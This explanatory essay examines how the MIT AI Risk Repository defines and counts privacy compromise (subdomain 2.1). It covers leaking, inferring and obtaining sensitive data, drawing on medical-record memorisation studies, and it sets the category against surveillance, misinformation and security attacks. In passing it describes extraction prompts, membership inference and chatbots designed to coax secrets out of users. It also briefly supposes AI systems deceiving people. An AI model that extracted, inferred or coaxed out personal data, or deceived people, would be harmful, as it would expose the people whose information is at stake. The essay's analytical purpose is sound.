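# Privacy compromise in the MIT AI Risk Repository: the definition of subdomain 2.1, its sources and its limits

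## The AI Risk Repository and the place of privacy in it

The AI Risk Repository is a free public collection of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), together with two schemes for sorting them. Its makers did not think up the risks themselves. They gathered them from frameworks that researchers, governments and companies had already published, and they still add new ones. The core team works at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and at the University of Queensland, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. (The MIT AI Risk Initiative is the wider programme that now houses the repository.)

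Two versions of one paper describe the project. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) came out with the database in August 2024. The journal *Patterns* published the second version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), on 30 March 2026. The database more than doubled in size between the two versions, so figures from the repository are hard to interpret without their year.

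The project began as a response to inconsistent vocabulary in lists of AI risks. Dozens of these lists were in circulation by 2024, mostly compiled without regard to one another, and the same word could stand for quite different harms. Slattery and colleagues give "privacy" as an example in the 2026 version. One writer may use "privacy risk" to mean that a model leaks its training data, while another may mean the loss of freedom from government surveillance. Both uses are ordinary, but the harms need different remedies. Removing home addresses from a training set, for example, does nothing about facial recognition in the street. If two companies each report that they have "addressed privacy", a regulator cannot tell from the word alone whether they did the same thing. The repository therefore places leaks under subdomain 2.1 and malicious surveillance under subdomain 4.1.

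### What the database holds

Each entry in the database describes one risk in the terms of its source document, with a quotation and a page number. On 4 April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched the Scopus index and seven preprint servers for documents. They then followed citations forwards and backwards and asked experts what they had missed. Five of them copied out the risks and tried not to reinterpret what the original authors had written.

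The repository's definition of "AI risk", in both versions, comes from the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body. It defines an AI risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence associated with the development or ...". This definition is very broad. It sets no minimum probability or amount of harm, and it does not require that such an occurrence has ever happened. In practice, a risk is in the database because someone included it in a framework.

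The team included only English-language documents that cover AI risks across several places and industries. They also left out documents devoted to a single category of risk, a rule they added after registering their study plan. This rule excludes a specialist taxonomy of privacy harms, however thorough. The database's privacy entries come instead from general lists of AI risks, so they are likely to be coarser than what a privacy scholar would write.

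### Two ways of sorting the same risks

Slattery and colleagues found that some of the frameworks they compared sorted risks by how they come about, and others by the harm that results. They could not merge the two kinds, so they built two taxonomies. They built each by best-fit framework synthesis, which means starting from one existing framework and revising it until it fits the collected material. Every risk can be classified in both taxonomies.

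The Causal Taxonomy has three factors, with the same definitions in 2024 and 2026.

| Factor | What the coder asks | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, AI, Other |
| Intent | Is the outcome an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, Unintentional, Other |
| Timing | Does the risk arise before or after deployment? | Pre-deployment, Post-deployment, Other |

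"Deployment" here means the point at which end users, not just developers, are using the product. "Other" covers sources that are silent or ambiguous, or that describe both possibilities. One example in the 2026 version is that an AI system might infringe people's privacy through the data it collects, the way it processes them or the conclusions it draws. This could happen on purpose or by accident, so the coders classified its intent as "Other". They code what the source presents and do not guess at what its author meant.

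In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues use the Causal Taxonomy to classify the risks in subdomain 2.1. They attribute 60% of these risks to AI systems and 26% to humans, and classify 14% as "Other". By comparison, they attribute 87% of the risks under false or misleading information to AI. In subdomain 2.1, 55% of the risks are unintentional, 13% are intentional and 32% are "Other", while 56% arise after deployment. The most common combination, an AI system causing the harm unintentionally, accounts for 42%.

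Slattery and colleagues suggest that the literature may be less settled about who is responsible for privacy risks, or that the subdomain is more complex than others. The second explanation seems more natural. Subdomain 2.1 covers both accidental leaks and deliberate attempts to extract personal data, so its profile would be mixed even if every author agreed about each case.

The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains:

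1. Discrimination & toxicity: biased treatment of people, and offensive or dangerous content
2. Privacy & security: exposed personal information, and attacks on AI systems
3. Misinformation: falsehoods that AI systems produce, and their effect on public debate
4. Malicious actors & misuse: propaganda, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons and fraud
5. Human-computer interaction: leaning too heavily on AI, and losing control over one's own decisions
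6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms: concentrated power, worse jobs, weak regulation, energy use
7. AI system safety, failures & limitations: systems that pursue goals of their own, fail at their tasks or work in ways nobody can explain

Domain 2, "Privacy & security", has two subdomains. Subdomain 2.1, "Compromise of privacy by obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information", roughly covers cases where private or confidential information ends up where it should not. Subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", covers weaknesses that somebody could exploit in AI systems or in the software and hardware around them. A figure for the whole domain therefore includes security risks and cannot be used as a figure for privacy alone.

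The paper and the project's website number two subdomains differently. In both versions of the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* reverses the two numbers. The numbers below are the paper's. In the supplement to the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues once misnumber the security subdomain as "2.1" when they report that 75% of its risks are intentional. That figure belongs to 2.2, and the figure for privacy compromise is the 13% given above.

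### From 777 risks to 1,725

The 2024 version is based on 777 risks from 43 documents, which the team sorted into 23 subdomains. The 2026 version is based on 1,725 risks from 74 documents and has 24 subdomains. The added subdomain, 7.6, covers risks from AI systems that interact with each other, so domain 2 has the same subdomains in both versions.

The growth came in three steps, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) sets out in round numbers. Version 2, in December 2024, added 13 frameworks and about 300 risk categories. Version 3, in April 2025, added 9 frameworks and about 600 categories. Version 4, in December 2025, added another 9 frameworks but only about 200 categories. (These rounded figures add up to somewhat more than 1,725, so the exact total in the paper is the better one to cite.)

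Version 4 appears to be the current one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide to its resources lists an April 2026 update to a different dataset, but the latest repository update it lists is from December 2025. Some of the project's other pages still give the older totals of more than 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks.

One update added about 600 categories from nine frameworks, and the next added about 200, also from nine. Authors evidently differ a great deal in how finely they divide their subject, and the repository keeps their divisions, which affects how its percentages should be read.

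### How common privacy compromise is

For each subdomain, Slattery and colleagues report the percentage of all risks in the database that fall under it and the percentage of documents that contain at least one such risk.

| | Risks, 2024 | Documents, 2024 | Risks, 2026 | Documents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 2, Privacy & security | 14% | 68% | 13% | 67% |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 7% | 61% | 5% | 56% |
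| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% | 32% | 7% | 34% |

Subdomain 2.1 looks minor by number of risks, but it is one of the most widespread categories in the repository by number of documents. In 2024, only unfair discrimination appeared in more documents, at 63%. By 2026, cyberattacks and weapons had also overtaken it, at 60%.

Privacy makes up 5% of the risks in the 2026 database but appears in 56% of the documents. That is about 86 of 1,725 risks and 41 of 74 documents, or about two privacy risks for each document that has any. A document counts once whether it has one privacy entry or twenty, and most general frameworks seem to have only one or two. Multi-agent risks are concentrated in fewer documents. They make up 3% of the database but appear in only 7% of documents, so about five documents supply some fifty risks, or ten each.

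Subdomain 2.1's 5% share is slightly more than it would have if the risks were spread evenly over the 24 subdomains, which would give each a little over 4%. Even the largest subdomains in the 2026 version hold only 8%. The coders place each risk in a single subdomain, so an entry that touches on privacy but fits better elsewhere is not counted under 2.1.

Privacy's share of the risks fell from 7% to 5% because the documents' lists of risks grew longer. The average document contributed about 18 risks in 2024 and about 23 in 2026, while the number of privacy risks per document that mentions privacy stayed at about two. The total number of privacy risks in the database rose by more than half, from about 54 (7% of 777), so the lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that interest in privacy declined.

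Even the share of documents is a loose measure of agreement, because some of the documents come from overlapping teams and are weaker evidence of a shared concern than independent papers would be. Three of the documents that count towards 2.1 in the 2026 version are successive taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, whose work also supplied the starting framework for the Domain Taxonomy.

Both columns measure how often general frameworks list this kind of risk and how finely they divide it. They do not measure how likely a privacy compromise is or how much damage it would do. In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues name as a limitation that the database does not capture likelihood or severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative therefore directs people to the repository to learn which risks exist, to a separate expert survey for which ones matter most, and to its incident tracker for reported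 harms.

The survey shows that the attention a risk receives can differ greatly from how severe experts think it is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on probability and severity, using the Delphi method, in which a panel gives its judgments over several rounds. According to MIT Sloan, the panel thought five risks were the most likely to produce the most severe harms over the next five years: dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Privacy is not among them. The subdomain that matches competitive pressures, 6.4, holds just 1% of the risks in the 2026 database and appears in 21% of the documents.

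This doesn't mean the panel considered privacy compromise a mild risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trajectories, so even a serious risk could rank below many others. Ranking risks by their worst outcomes also tends to place harms that strike many people at once above harms that reach people one at a time, as many leaks of personal data do.

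The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, automatically and provisionally sorts its incidents by the repository's domains. An undated count puts 76 under Privacy & security and 283 under Malicious actors, whereas the two domains contain similar shares of the risks in the 2026 version of the repository (13% and 16%). The comparison is crude because the 76 include security incidents and so overstate the number for subdomain 2.1. But the count may also miss privacy harms, because an incident is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. A person may never learn that a model has correctly inferred their medical history, whereas a fraud victim usually finds out.

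## What counts as obtaining, leaking and correctly inferring

Subdomain 2.1 has a label, a two-sentence short description and a detailed description of several paragraphs. Neither description is the whole definition, because Slattery and colleagues used the two together to settle what each subdomain means, as they explain in the supplement to the 2026 version. The descriptions also don't quite match each other or the label.

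In the 2024 version, Slattery and colleagues' short description covers AI systems that "memorize and leak sensitive personal data" and systems that "infer private information about individuals without their consent". It adds that "unexpected or unauthorized sharing of data and information" may "compromise user expectation of privacy", help identity thieves or lead to the "loss of confidential intellectual property". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website has the same text, apart from one missing verb near the end.

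| | Label | Short description (2024) | Detailed description (2024 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | "obtaining" | no matching verb | systems that "collect and divulge" information; coaxing users; membership inference |
| Leaking | "leaking" | "memorize and leak" | "inadvertently reproduce or leak" |
| Inferring | "correctly inferring" | "infer", without "correctly" | inferences from "predictive correlations" |
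| What information | "sensitive information" | "sensitive personal data"; "private information" | names, addresses, medical records, protected traits, intellectual property |
| Whose information | no mention | individuals, and owners of intellectual property | "individuals or corporations" |
| Consent | no mention | "without their consent"; "unexpected or unauthorized" | no consent to sharing with others |

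The short description has no equivalent for two words in the label, "correctly" and "obtaining". "Correctly" excludes false guesses about people from the subdomain. Slattery and colleagues use "obtaining" inconsistently. In the 2026 supplement, it is missing from the table of how common each subdomain is and from the key to the table that matches documents to subdomains, but it appears in the tables of causes. The drafts of the taxonomy lacked it too (the wording goes back to a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which has one entry for leaking sensitive information and another for correctly inferring it), and the supplement's list of changes includes no reason for adding it. The 2024 version's table of how common each subdomain is includes "obtaining", so the 2026 omission looks like a leftover from a draft rather than a decision to narrow the category.

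It still matters to anyone who applies the definition. Suppose a company gathers posts from a medical forum, stores them and never reveals them. The label covers this, but the first sentence of the short description does not clearly cover it. The phrase "collect and divulge" in the detailed description, read strictly, would require both acts. The label is probably the better guide, because the detailed description also lists ways of acquiring information that need not involve divulging it.

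### Leaking

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in its training text, with a small correction after each miss. For most text, the corrections teach it general patterns. A street address has hardly any pattern to learn, so the model can predict it only by memorising it. When the surrounding words come up again later, the model may rate the address as the most likely continuation. *Measuring Privacy Risks*, a guide from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, attributes memorisation to the models' huge number of parameters, repetition in the training data and a training objective that penalises any departure from the text.

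Developers of general chatbots crawl the internet for training text, which brings in people's addresses, while developers of medical models often train them further on patient records, as *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes. Both kinds of model can repeat this personal data after deployment. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that queries could extract word-for-word passages of training text from a language model, some containing personal information. Later research has made it harder to say who is at risk. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a name appeared in the training data was a poor predictor of whether a small Llama model would reproduce it. If that holds more widely, removing repeated entries from a dataset would not be enough to protect the people in it.

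It is hard to show that a model has leaked something rather than inferred it. Anyone who knows some medicine can guess that a record full of insulin prescriptions belongs to a person with diabetes, and a model that makes the same guess has not necessarily reproduced anybody's record. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in electronic health records (EHRs) in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a small GPT-2-type model on the hospital records of 228,508 patients, writing each record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and other events. Then they tested the model on patients from the training data and on patients who were not in that data. If it does better on the first group, the reason is probably memorisation.

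One of their tests concerned depression. They picked 300 patients with the diagnosis from each group. For each patient, they gave the model just enough of the start of the record to identify that person, without including the diagnosis, and had it generate 20 continuations. At the stage of training where the model predicted unseen records best, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for unseen patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −2.6 to +1.6 percentage points, so there was no sign that the model was reproducing diagnoses from its training records. In another test, the model had to reconstruct 100 consecutive codes from the preceding part of the record, and it did at most 0.7 percentage points better on patients it had trained on.

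Their most sensitive test used a second model. Before training it, Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Because the labels were random, the model could recover them better than chance only by memorising them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. To check that the test could detect strong memorisation, they also deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, which scored 1.000.

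The full-size model had therefore memorised a little about its patients as a group, but these tests gave no reliable way to learn a particular patient's diagnosis. This is only partly reassuring, because the depression test used deliberately short prompts and averages can hide a few patients whose records the model memorised well. The model also has only 49.5 million parameters and was trained on codes instead of prose, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial chatbots.

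### Correctly inferring

A model doesn't need a stored record of a person to infer an attribute. It learns in training which facts tend to occur together, and given enough facts about somebody new, it can estimate one that is missing. Stibbe and colleagues, for example, also ran the depression test on patients without the diagnosis. Among patients the model had never seen, depression turned up in 16.8% of continuations for those with the diagnosis and 12.0% for those without it. The difference presumably comes from correlations between depression and the few codes in the prompt.

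A model can infer a diagnosis much better when it has more of the patient's record. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied EHRMamba2, another model of hospital records. They gave it the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of a patient's record, after removing any code directly related to the condition, and sampled many continuations. They flagged a record if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of these. They flagged no records when the model had only demographic facts such as age and sex. With 50 codes, the results were as follows.

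| Type of diagnosis | Patients who have it | Records flagged | Flags that were right | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 23 | 41% | 2% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 162 | 58% | 8% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 202 | 72% | 11% |

The model missed most mental health diagnoses, but when it flagged one, it was right 72% of the time. Only 6% of the patients had such a diagnosis. GovTech Singapore recommends comparing how often a guess is right with how common the trait is. Someone who guesses that everyone in a room is right-handed will mostly be correct without having learned anything about anyone.

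There is a complication. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed the test to detect memorisation, and they seem to have drawn the patients from the model's own training data. A right answer could therefore be a leak, an inference or some of both, and the table can't show which. They looked at individual cases to tell them apart. One record contained a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. They considered this reasonable, because low counts are common in people with HIV. Another record contained little more than a 48-year-old's history of falls and a short visit to the emergency department, yet the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. They marked this case for further investigation as possible memorisation. (Heavy drinkers do fall more often, so even here the model may have picked up a real correlation.)

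Health records are unusually tidy, but the same thing happens with ordinary writing. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security and privacy study, recounts that Staab and colleagues had already shown that language models can work out a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues. Researchers were profiling authors from their texts long before that. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), language models make this profiling more accurate and possible at scale, and some can now do it from images too.

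Not everyone separates inferring from leaking as the repository does. *InferPriv* (2026) tests what a stranger could guess about someone from a single outgoing message. Its subtitle uses the phrase "inferential privacy leakage", but in the repository's terms this is inferring. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can reduce leaks by deleting records before training, but deleting one person's record does little to stop a model from inferring the same fact from what that person writes later.

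### Obtaining

Slattery and colleagues do not say what "obtaining" covers in either description, so readers have to work it out from the examples in the detailed one. The clearest example is collecting sensitive information without consent. Building profiles of users and using their data to train AI systems probably also count. Slattery and colleagues mention both in the same sentence as inference, but a company can do either without inferring anything.

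People can also hand over the information themselves. The detailed description includes maliciously designing or using AI to exploit people's trust so that they share private facts about themselves or others. *Beyond PII* notes that persuasive, human-like chatbots make users more likely to disclose more than they intend. Slattery and colleagues list this route only under intentional causes, so it is unclear where to classify a chatbot that draws out secrets merely because it is friendly. Classification is harder still because the short description of subdomain 5.1, on overreliance, also mentions malicious actors who exploit trust to harvest information.

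The least familiar route is membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. GovTech Singapore explains that this is possible because models tend to be more confident about data they were trained on. It becomes a privacy problem when being in the dataset reveals something sensitive about a person, and GovTech Singapore gives disease registries and lists of welfare recipients as examples. Often it is harmless, since few people would mind if someone discovered that a model had trained on their published article.

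Despite its name, membership inference fits awkwardly under "correctly inferring", because an outsider infers a fact about the model's training data, whereas in attribute inference the model infers a fact about a person. It could also count as a leak, since the model's behaviour reveals the answer. Slattery and colleagues don't assign it to any of the three verbs. "Obtaining" seems closest, because the outsider sets out to acquire information and the model never has to output it.

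### One diagnosis, three routes

Suppose a woman has HIV and has told only her doctor.

A patient's diagnosis leaks if her clinic's notes end up in a model's training data and the model later reproduces the line with her name and condition.

In the second case, the training data contains no document about her diagnosis. She asks an AI assistant about her tiredness and pastes in some blood results, including a very low CD4 count. The assistant concludes that she probably has HIV and adds this to a profile that her employer can see. She shared the blood results, but she never disclosed the diagnosis or agreed to anyone inferring it. If she did not have HIV, the guess would still harm her, but the case would fall outside subdomain 2.1, which covers inferences only when they are correct.

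In the third case, a hospital trains a model only on patients from its HIV registry. An insurer that already holds part of one patient's record establishes that the record was in the training data. Because everyone in the registry has HIV, the insurer has obtained her diagnosis, even though the model has produced no text about her.

Removing her record before training would have prevented the first and third outcomes. It would have done nothing about the second.

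### Whose information, and whose consent

The descriptions contain no test for what makes information "sensitive". The examples suggest a low bar, since they include names and addresses as well as medical records. Tonekaboni and colleagues used a much stricter standard, counting only diagnoses that carry a social stigma. They noted that the right standard depends on the setting, and that revealing a low white blood cell count is far less risky than revealing that someone has HIV. In the repository, both would probably count as sensitive, because both come from a medical record.

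The consent requirement is also looser than it first appears. In the short description, "without their consent" most naturally goes with inferring, while the second sentence refers to sharing that is "unexpected or unauthorized". "Unexpected" covers more than a lack of formal consent, since someone may have accepted a company's terms and still be surprised by what it does with the data. This matters most for inference, because people can hardly consent in advance to a conclusion they don't know is possible. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) observes that what people tell a chatbot can reveal things they don't expect once it is combined with their other disclosures.

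Not every inference about a sensitive fact is a violation, either. Tonekaboni and colleagues want a medical model to suspect tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. They draw on the idea of contextual integrity, which defines a breach of privacy as a flow of information that violates the norms of its setting. A patient who consults a doctor expects a diagnosis. Giving the same conclusion to an employer could breach the patient's privacy, even if the model and the evidence were identical. The descriptions don't mention contextual integrity, but the condition about consent helps to make the same distinction.

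Consent is even harder to establish when one person shares another's private information. When a user describes a friend's illness to a chatbot, only the user has agreed to the conversation. The detailed description allows for this case by mentioning users who share information about others.

Companies can be victims too. The detailed description refers to information that "individuals or corporations" do not consent to share, and both descriptions include intellectual property. This stretches the ordinary meaning of privacy, since a trade secret need not concern any person. The short description limits the intellectual property to what is "confidential", and Slattery and colleagues discuss the copying of published, copyrighted work under subdomain 6.3, on the devaluation of human effort. A model's reproduction of a company's secret source code therefore belongs in 2.1, while its reproduction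 of a published novel fits better in 6.3, even though the mechanism is the same.

The main example of a corporate victim is Samsung. In 2023, some of its employees pasted confidential material into ChatGPT while using it for help with coding, and the material reached OpenAI, the company that runs the chatbot. Slattery and colleagues present this as an accidental leak of intellectual property, right after a sentence about models that save and reproduce what users have told them. But in their account of the case, ChatGPT does not reproduce anything. The employees leaked the material, and OpenAI obtained it without seeking it. The case therefore fits the second sentence of the short description, on unauthorised sharing, much better than the first, on systems that memorise or infer.

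Slattery and colleagues also cite a wrong source for the Samsung story. In both versions, they credit it to Cunha and Estima (2023) and to a 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which cannot have reported the incident because ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. The same two citations support the two sentences before the story, on inference and on models that reproduce earlier conversations, and were probably carried over by mistake.

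## How privacy compromise is told apart from surveillance, false information and security attacks

Many AI risks belong in more than one category. In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues describe the domains of their taxonomy as not mutually exclusive, but they code each risk only in the "single most relevant category". Their example of a risk that fits two domains is disinformation written by AI, which is relevant to both domain 3, on misinformation, and domain 4, on malicious actors.

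Unlike the Causal Taxonomy, the Domain Taxonomy has no "Other" option for ambiguous cases. A coder who hesitates between privacy and surveillance must pick one, and the result looks the same as an easy decision. Slattery and colleagues don't define "most relevant" any further. Their coders classify a risk by how the source presents it, so two papers about the same event could be placed in different subdomains if one stresses the stolen data and the other stresses the faulty software.

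### Surveillance

Subdomain 4.1 covers the use of AI for "malicious surveillance", along with disinformation, censorship and propaganda, "with the aim of manipulating political processes, public opinion, and behavior". The detailed description in the 2026 version adds the mass gathering of personal data, software that links large datasets more cheaply than human analysts can, and states that use the results for oppression.

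Subdomain 2.1 does not require malice, scale or a political goal. Surveillance nearly always involves obtaining or inferring sensitive information, so most surveillance that fits 4.1 would also fit 2.1, but the purpose of the surveillance makes 4.1 the better choice.

This division is older than the repository. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) put correct inferences about people under information hazards, meaning risks from spreading true information, and "illegitimate surveillance and censorship" under malicious uses. Their concern about surveillance was that a language model can learn from a few examples to pick out one kind of text, such as criticism of a government. That would make it cheaper to find dissenters, and people who expect to be watched may start to censor themselves.

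The two categories overlapped even then. In their discussion of inference, Weidinger and colleagues also mention that government surveillance agencies could harm people by relying on a model's conclusions about them. They illustrate inference with a user who asks about a politician's private life in order to bribe, blackmail, stalk or harass, so bad intent alone evidently did not exclude a case from their privacy category.

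Surveillance had its own entry in the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which Slattery and colleagues used as their starting framework. In their first revision, Slattery and colleagues removed the word from the labels and called 4.1 "Disinformation and manipulation at scale". In the second, they restored it and renamed 4.1 "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". They don't explain either change, but in the second revision they were rewording labels to cover AI that does more than generate text. They may have restored surveillance for that reason, since it consists mostly of analysing data.

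The repository therefore has no separate figure for surveillance. Subdomain 4.1 contains 6% of the risks in the 2026 version and appears in 51% of the documents, but these figures also cover disinformation, propaganda and censorship.

The word "malicious" also leaves some surveillance uncovered. An employer who tracks staff with AI, or a shop that recognises returning customers by their faces, may not want to manipulate politics or public opinion. If the system obtains or infers sensitive information without consent, 2.1 is probably the closest category. The detailed description of 6.1, on concentrated power, also mentions governments that use centralised AI for overly aggressive surveillance. Someone searching the database for surveillance risks would therefore need to look in at least three subdomains.

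### False information

Subdomain 3.1 is the nearest alternative for the wrong guesses about people that 2.1 excludes. It covers AI systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information.

Weidinger and colleagues' heading refers to correct inference, but in their discussion they point out that a model can also harm the people it misclassifies, because a wrong guess exposes them to discrimination just as a right one does. Slattery and colleagues don't mention misclassified people in their descriptions of 2.1.

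The output of a single system can fall on both sides of the boundary. In the test by Tonekaboni and colleagues described earlier, a model of hospital records flagged 202 patients as having a mental health diagnosis, and 72% of the flags were correct. If a hospital ran such a model and carelessly sent all 202 flags to the patients' employers, it would compromise the privacy of about 145 patients under 2.1 and spread false information about the other 57, although all of them would have much the same complaint.

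Subdomain 3.1 does not fit those 57 perfectly either. Its short description concerns people who are harmed by acting on a false belief, whereas here the employers hold the false belief and the patients are harmed. But no other subdomain seems to fit an accidental falsehood about an individual any better.

In the definition of subdomain 2.1, "correctly" applies only to inferring, which matters when a model repeats an old record. Weidinger and colleagues note that the same sentence can be true at one time and false at another. If a model gives the address of someone who moved years ago, its answer is now false, but it has still leaked real personal data. Subdomain 2.1 seems a better fit than false information, especially if the person's family still lives there.

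### Security attacks

An exploitable flaw can belong in subdomain 2.2 even if the system holds no personal data, as when an attacker slightly alters a model's inputs to make it give wrong answers. A model can also compromise privacy without any attack, for example by giving a stranger's address to an ordinary user.

Attacks that aim at private information are harder to place, because the same extraction attack could fit both 2.1 and 2.2. The detailed description of 2.1 includes membership inference and prompts designed to extract private information from a model. The short description of 2.2 includes "data and privacy breaches" among the results of a vulnerability, and its detailed description includes attacks that extract a model's data.

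One way to classify a risk is to ask whether it would remain if the information were not sensitive. Slattery and colleagues don't propose this test, but it agrees with most of their examples. A fault in a graphics processor that lets an intruder change a model's parameters is dangerous whatever the model has learned, so it belongs in 2.2. Membership inference is a risk mainly when the data is sensitive, so it belongs in 2.1.

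### Misplaced trust and copied works

The 2022 taxonomy had a separate entry for exploiting users' trust to obtain their private information. The repository splits this material between 2.1 and 5.1, which covers overreliance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website brings 5.1 closer to privacy than the 2026 paper does, because its description of 5.1 refers to harvesting "personal information" rather than just "information".

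Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people revealed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. They also suggest that some people confide in chatbots because they don't fear being judged. A source fits subdomain 5.1 if it is mainly about this misplaced trust, and 2.1 if it is about someone who sets out to collect the private information.

Copied works are easier to classify because 2.1 covers only confidential ones. If a chatbot reproduces a novelist's published book, the novelist loses income or control over the work rather than privacy, which suggests the case belongs in 6.3.

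### What the causal profiles add

The table gives the 2026 figures for each of these subdomains. "Other" accounts for the remainder in each pair of columns on cause and intent.

| Subdomain | Caused by AI | Caused by humans | Intentional | Unintentional | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 60% | 26% | 13% | 55% | 56% |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 5% | 78% | 75% | 14% | 58% |
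| 3.1 False or misleading information | 87% | 4% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 11% | 72% | 89% | 0% | 90% |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 23% | 45% | 12% | 58% | 88% |
| 6.3 Devaluation of human effort | 35% | 48% | 35% | 19% | 58% |

Privacy compromise (2.1) looks much more like false information than like surveillance (4.1) or security attacks (2.2). Authors mostly present it as something an AI system does by accident, while they present surveillance and security attacks as things people do on purpose. Privacy compromise can also begin earlier, when a developer collects the training data, whereas surveillance and disinformation (both in 4.1) are uses of a finished system.

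These profiles are weak evidence that the boundaries work. The description of 4.1 requires an aim, so coders would naturally put accidents elsewhere, which partly explains why 4.1 has no unintentional risks. The figures for 3.1 are more informative, because the coders classified 9% of its risks as intentional even though its description covers only information that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. They may have been thinking of AI systems that deceive people in pursuit of a goal, or applied the description loosely.

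Intent also cannot determine which category an individual risk belongs to. Deliberate human acts make up 12% of the risks in 2.1, so a source that describes a malicious person is not necessarily about surveillance or security.

### Some hard cases

Slattery and colleagues don't work through cases like the following, so these placements are inferences from their 2026 descriptions.

Suppose a police force uses AI to infer people's political views from their public posts. If the inferences are correct, the case fits 2.1, because political views are plausibly sensitive and nobody agreed to the inference. If the police want to find and intimidate opponents of the government, 4.1 fits better. The case would stay in 2.1 if they used the same software and posts to investigate a threat legitimately. An outsider may not know their purpose, and so may not be able to classify the case.

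A stalker who uses AI to work out where someone took a photograph is malicious, but is pursuing one person and has no political aim. This case fits 2.1, and the example of the politician in Weidinger and colleagues supports this classification. If the stalker then blackmails the victim, 4.3 would fit better, since it covers blackmail and other ways of gaining a personal advantage. If the AI picks the wrong street, the inference falls outside 2.1.

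Chat logs that a thief steals through a flaw in a company's software belong mainly in 2.2, though 2.1 could be justified if the source focuses on what the logs revealed. The classification is clearer when nobody breaks in. Weidinger and colleagues recount that Lee Luda, a chatbot from the company Scatterlab, disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Scatterlab had also uploaded a model to GitHub, a code-sharing site, with data that exposed personal information. The company faced a class-action lawsuit and a fine for harvesting user data without consent. All of this fits 2.1, which covers both obtaining and leaking such information.

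A chatbot built to coax secrets out of its users matches the detailed description of subdomain 2.1 almost word for word. Subdomain 5.1 fits less well, because only 2% of its risks are classified as deliberate human acts. A chatbot that imitates a relative to get someone's bank details fits 4.3 instead, because the detailed description of that subdomain covers scammers who impersonate a trusted contact.

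The most awkward case is a false accusation mixed with true personal details. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a private citizen, and it falsely says that he murdered his children but correctly gives his home town and the number of his children. The accusation fits 3.1. The true details could fit 2.1 if he would not expect a chatbot to share them, and they make the accusation worse by identifying him and making the story more believable. Under the single-category rule, 3.1 is probably the right choice, since most of the harm comes from the false accusation. But the code would then not show that the case also involved his personal data, which would matter to whoever had to fix the problem, because correcting the accusation would not remove the true details.

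### How reliable the coding is

Nobody knows how often two people would classify cases like these the same way. In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues report that a single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. One author had coded all 777 risks in the 2024 version, which probably helped consistency but left no second set of codes to compare. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that coding every risk twice would reduce the risk of bias and error, and that they have not formally tested whether outside users can sort new risks reliably.

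They did measure agreement at an earlier stage, when two of them practised deciding which articles to keep and agreed on 21 of 23. But keeping or rejecting an article is presumably easier than choosing among 24 subdomains, so we can infer little about the coding from this result.

A few debatable coding decisions could also noticeably change the figures for 2.1. Slattery and colleagues assigned 1,506 of the 1,725 risks to the Domain Taxonomy. The rest lacked the necessary detail or did not meet their definition of a risk. The shares of the seven domains add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of those 1,506. If so, the 5% in 2.1 amounts to about 75 risks, rather than the 86 or so it would be if the shares covered the whole database. About ten of the 75, or 13%, are intentional. If the coders had put ten more deliberate extraction attacks in 2.1 instead of 2.2, that share would have risen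 to nearly a quarter.

### Incidents and governance documents

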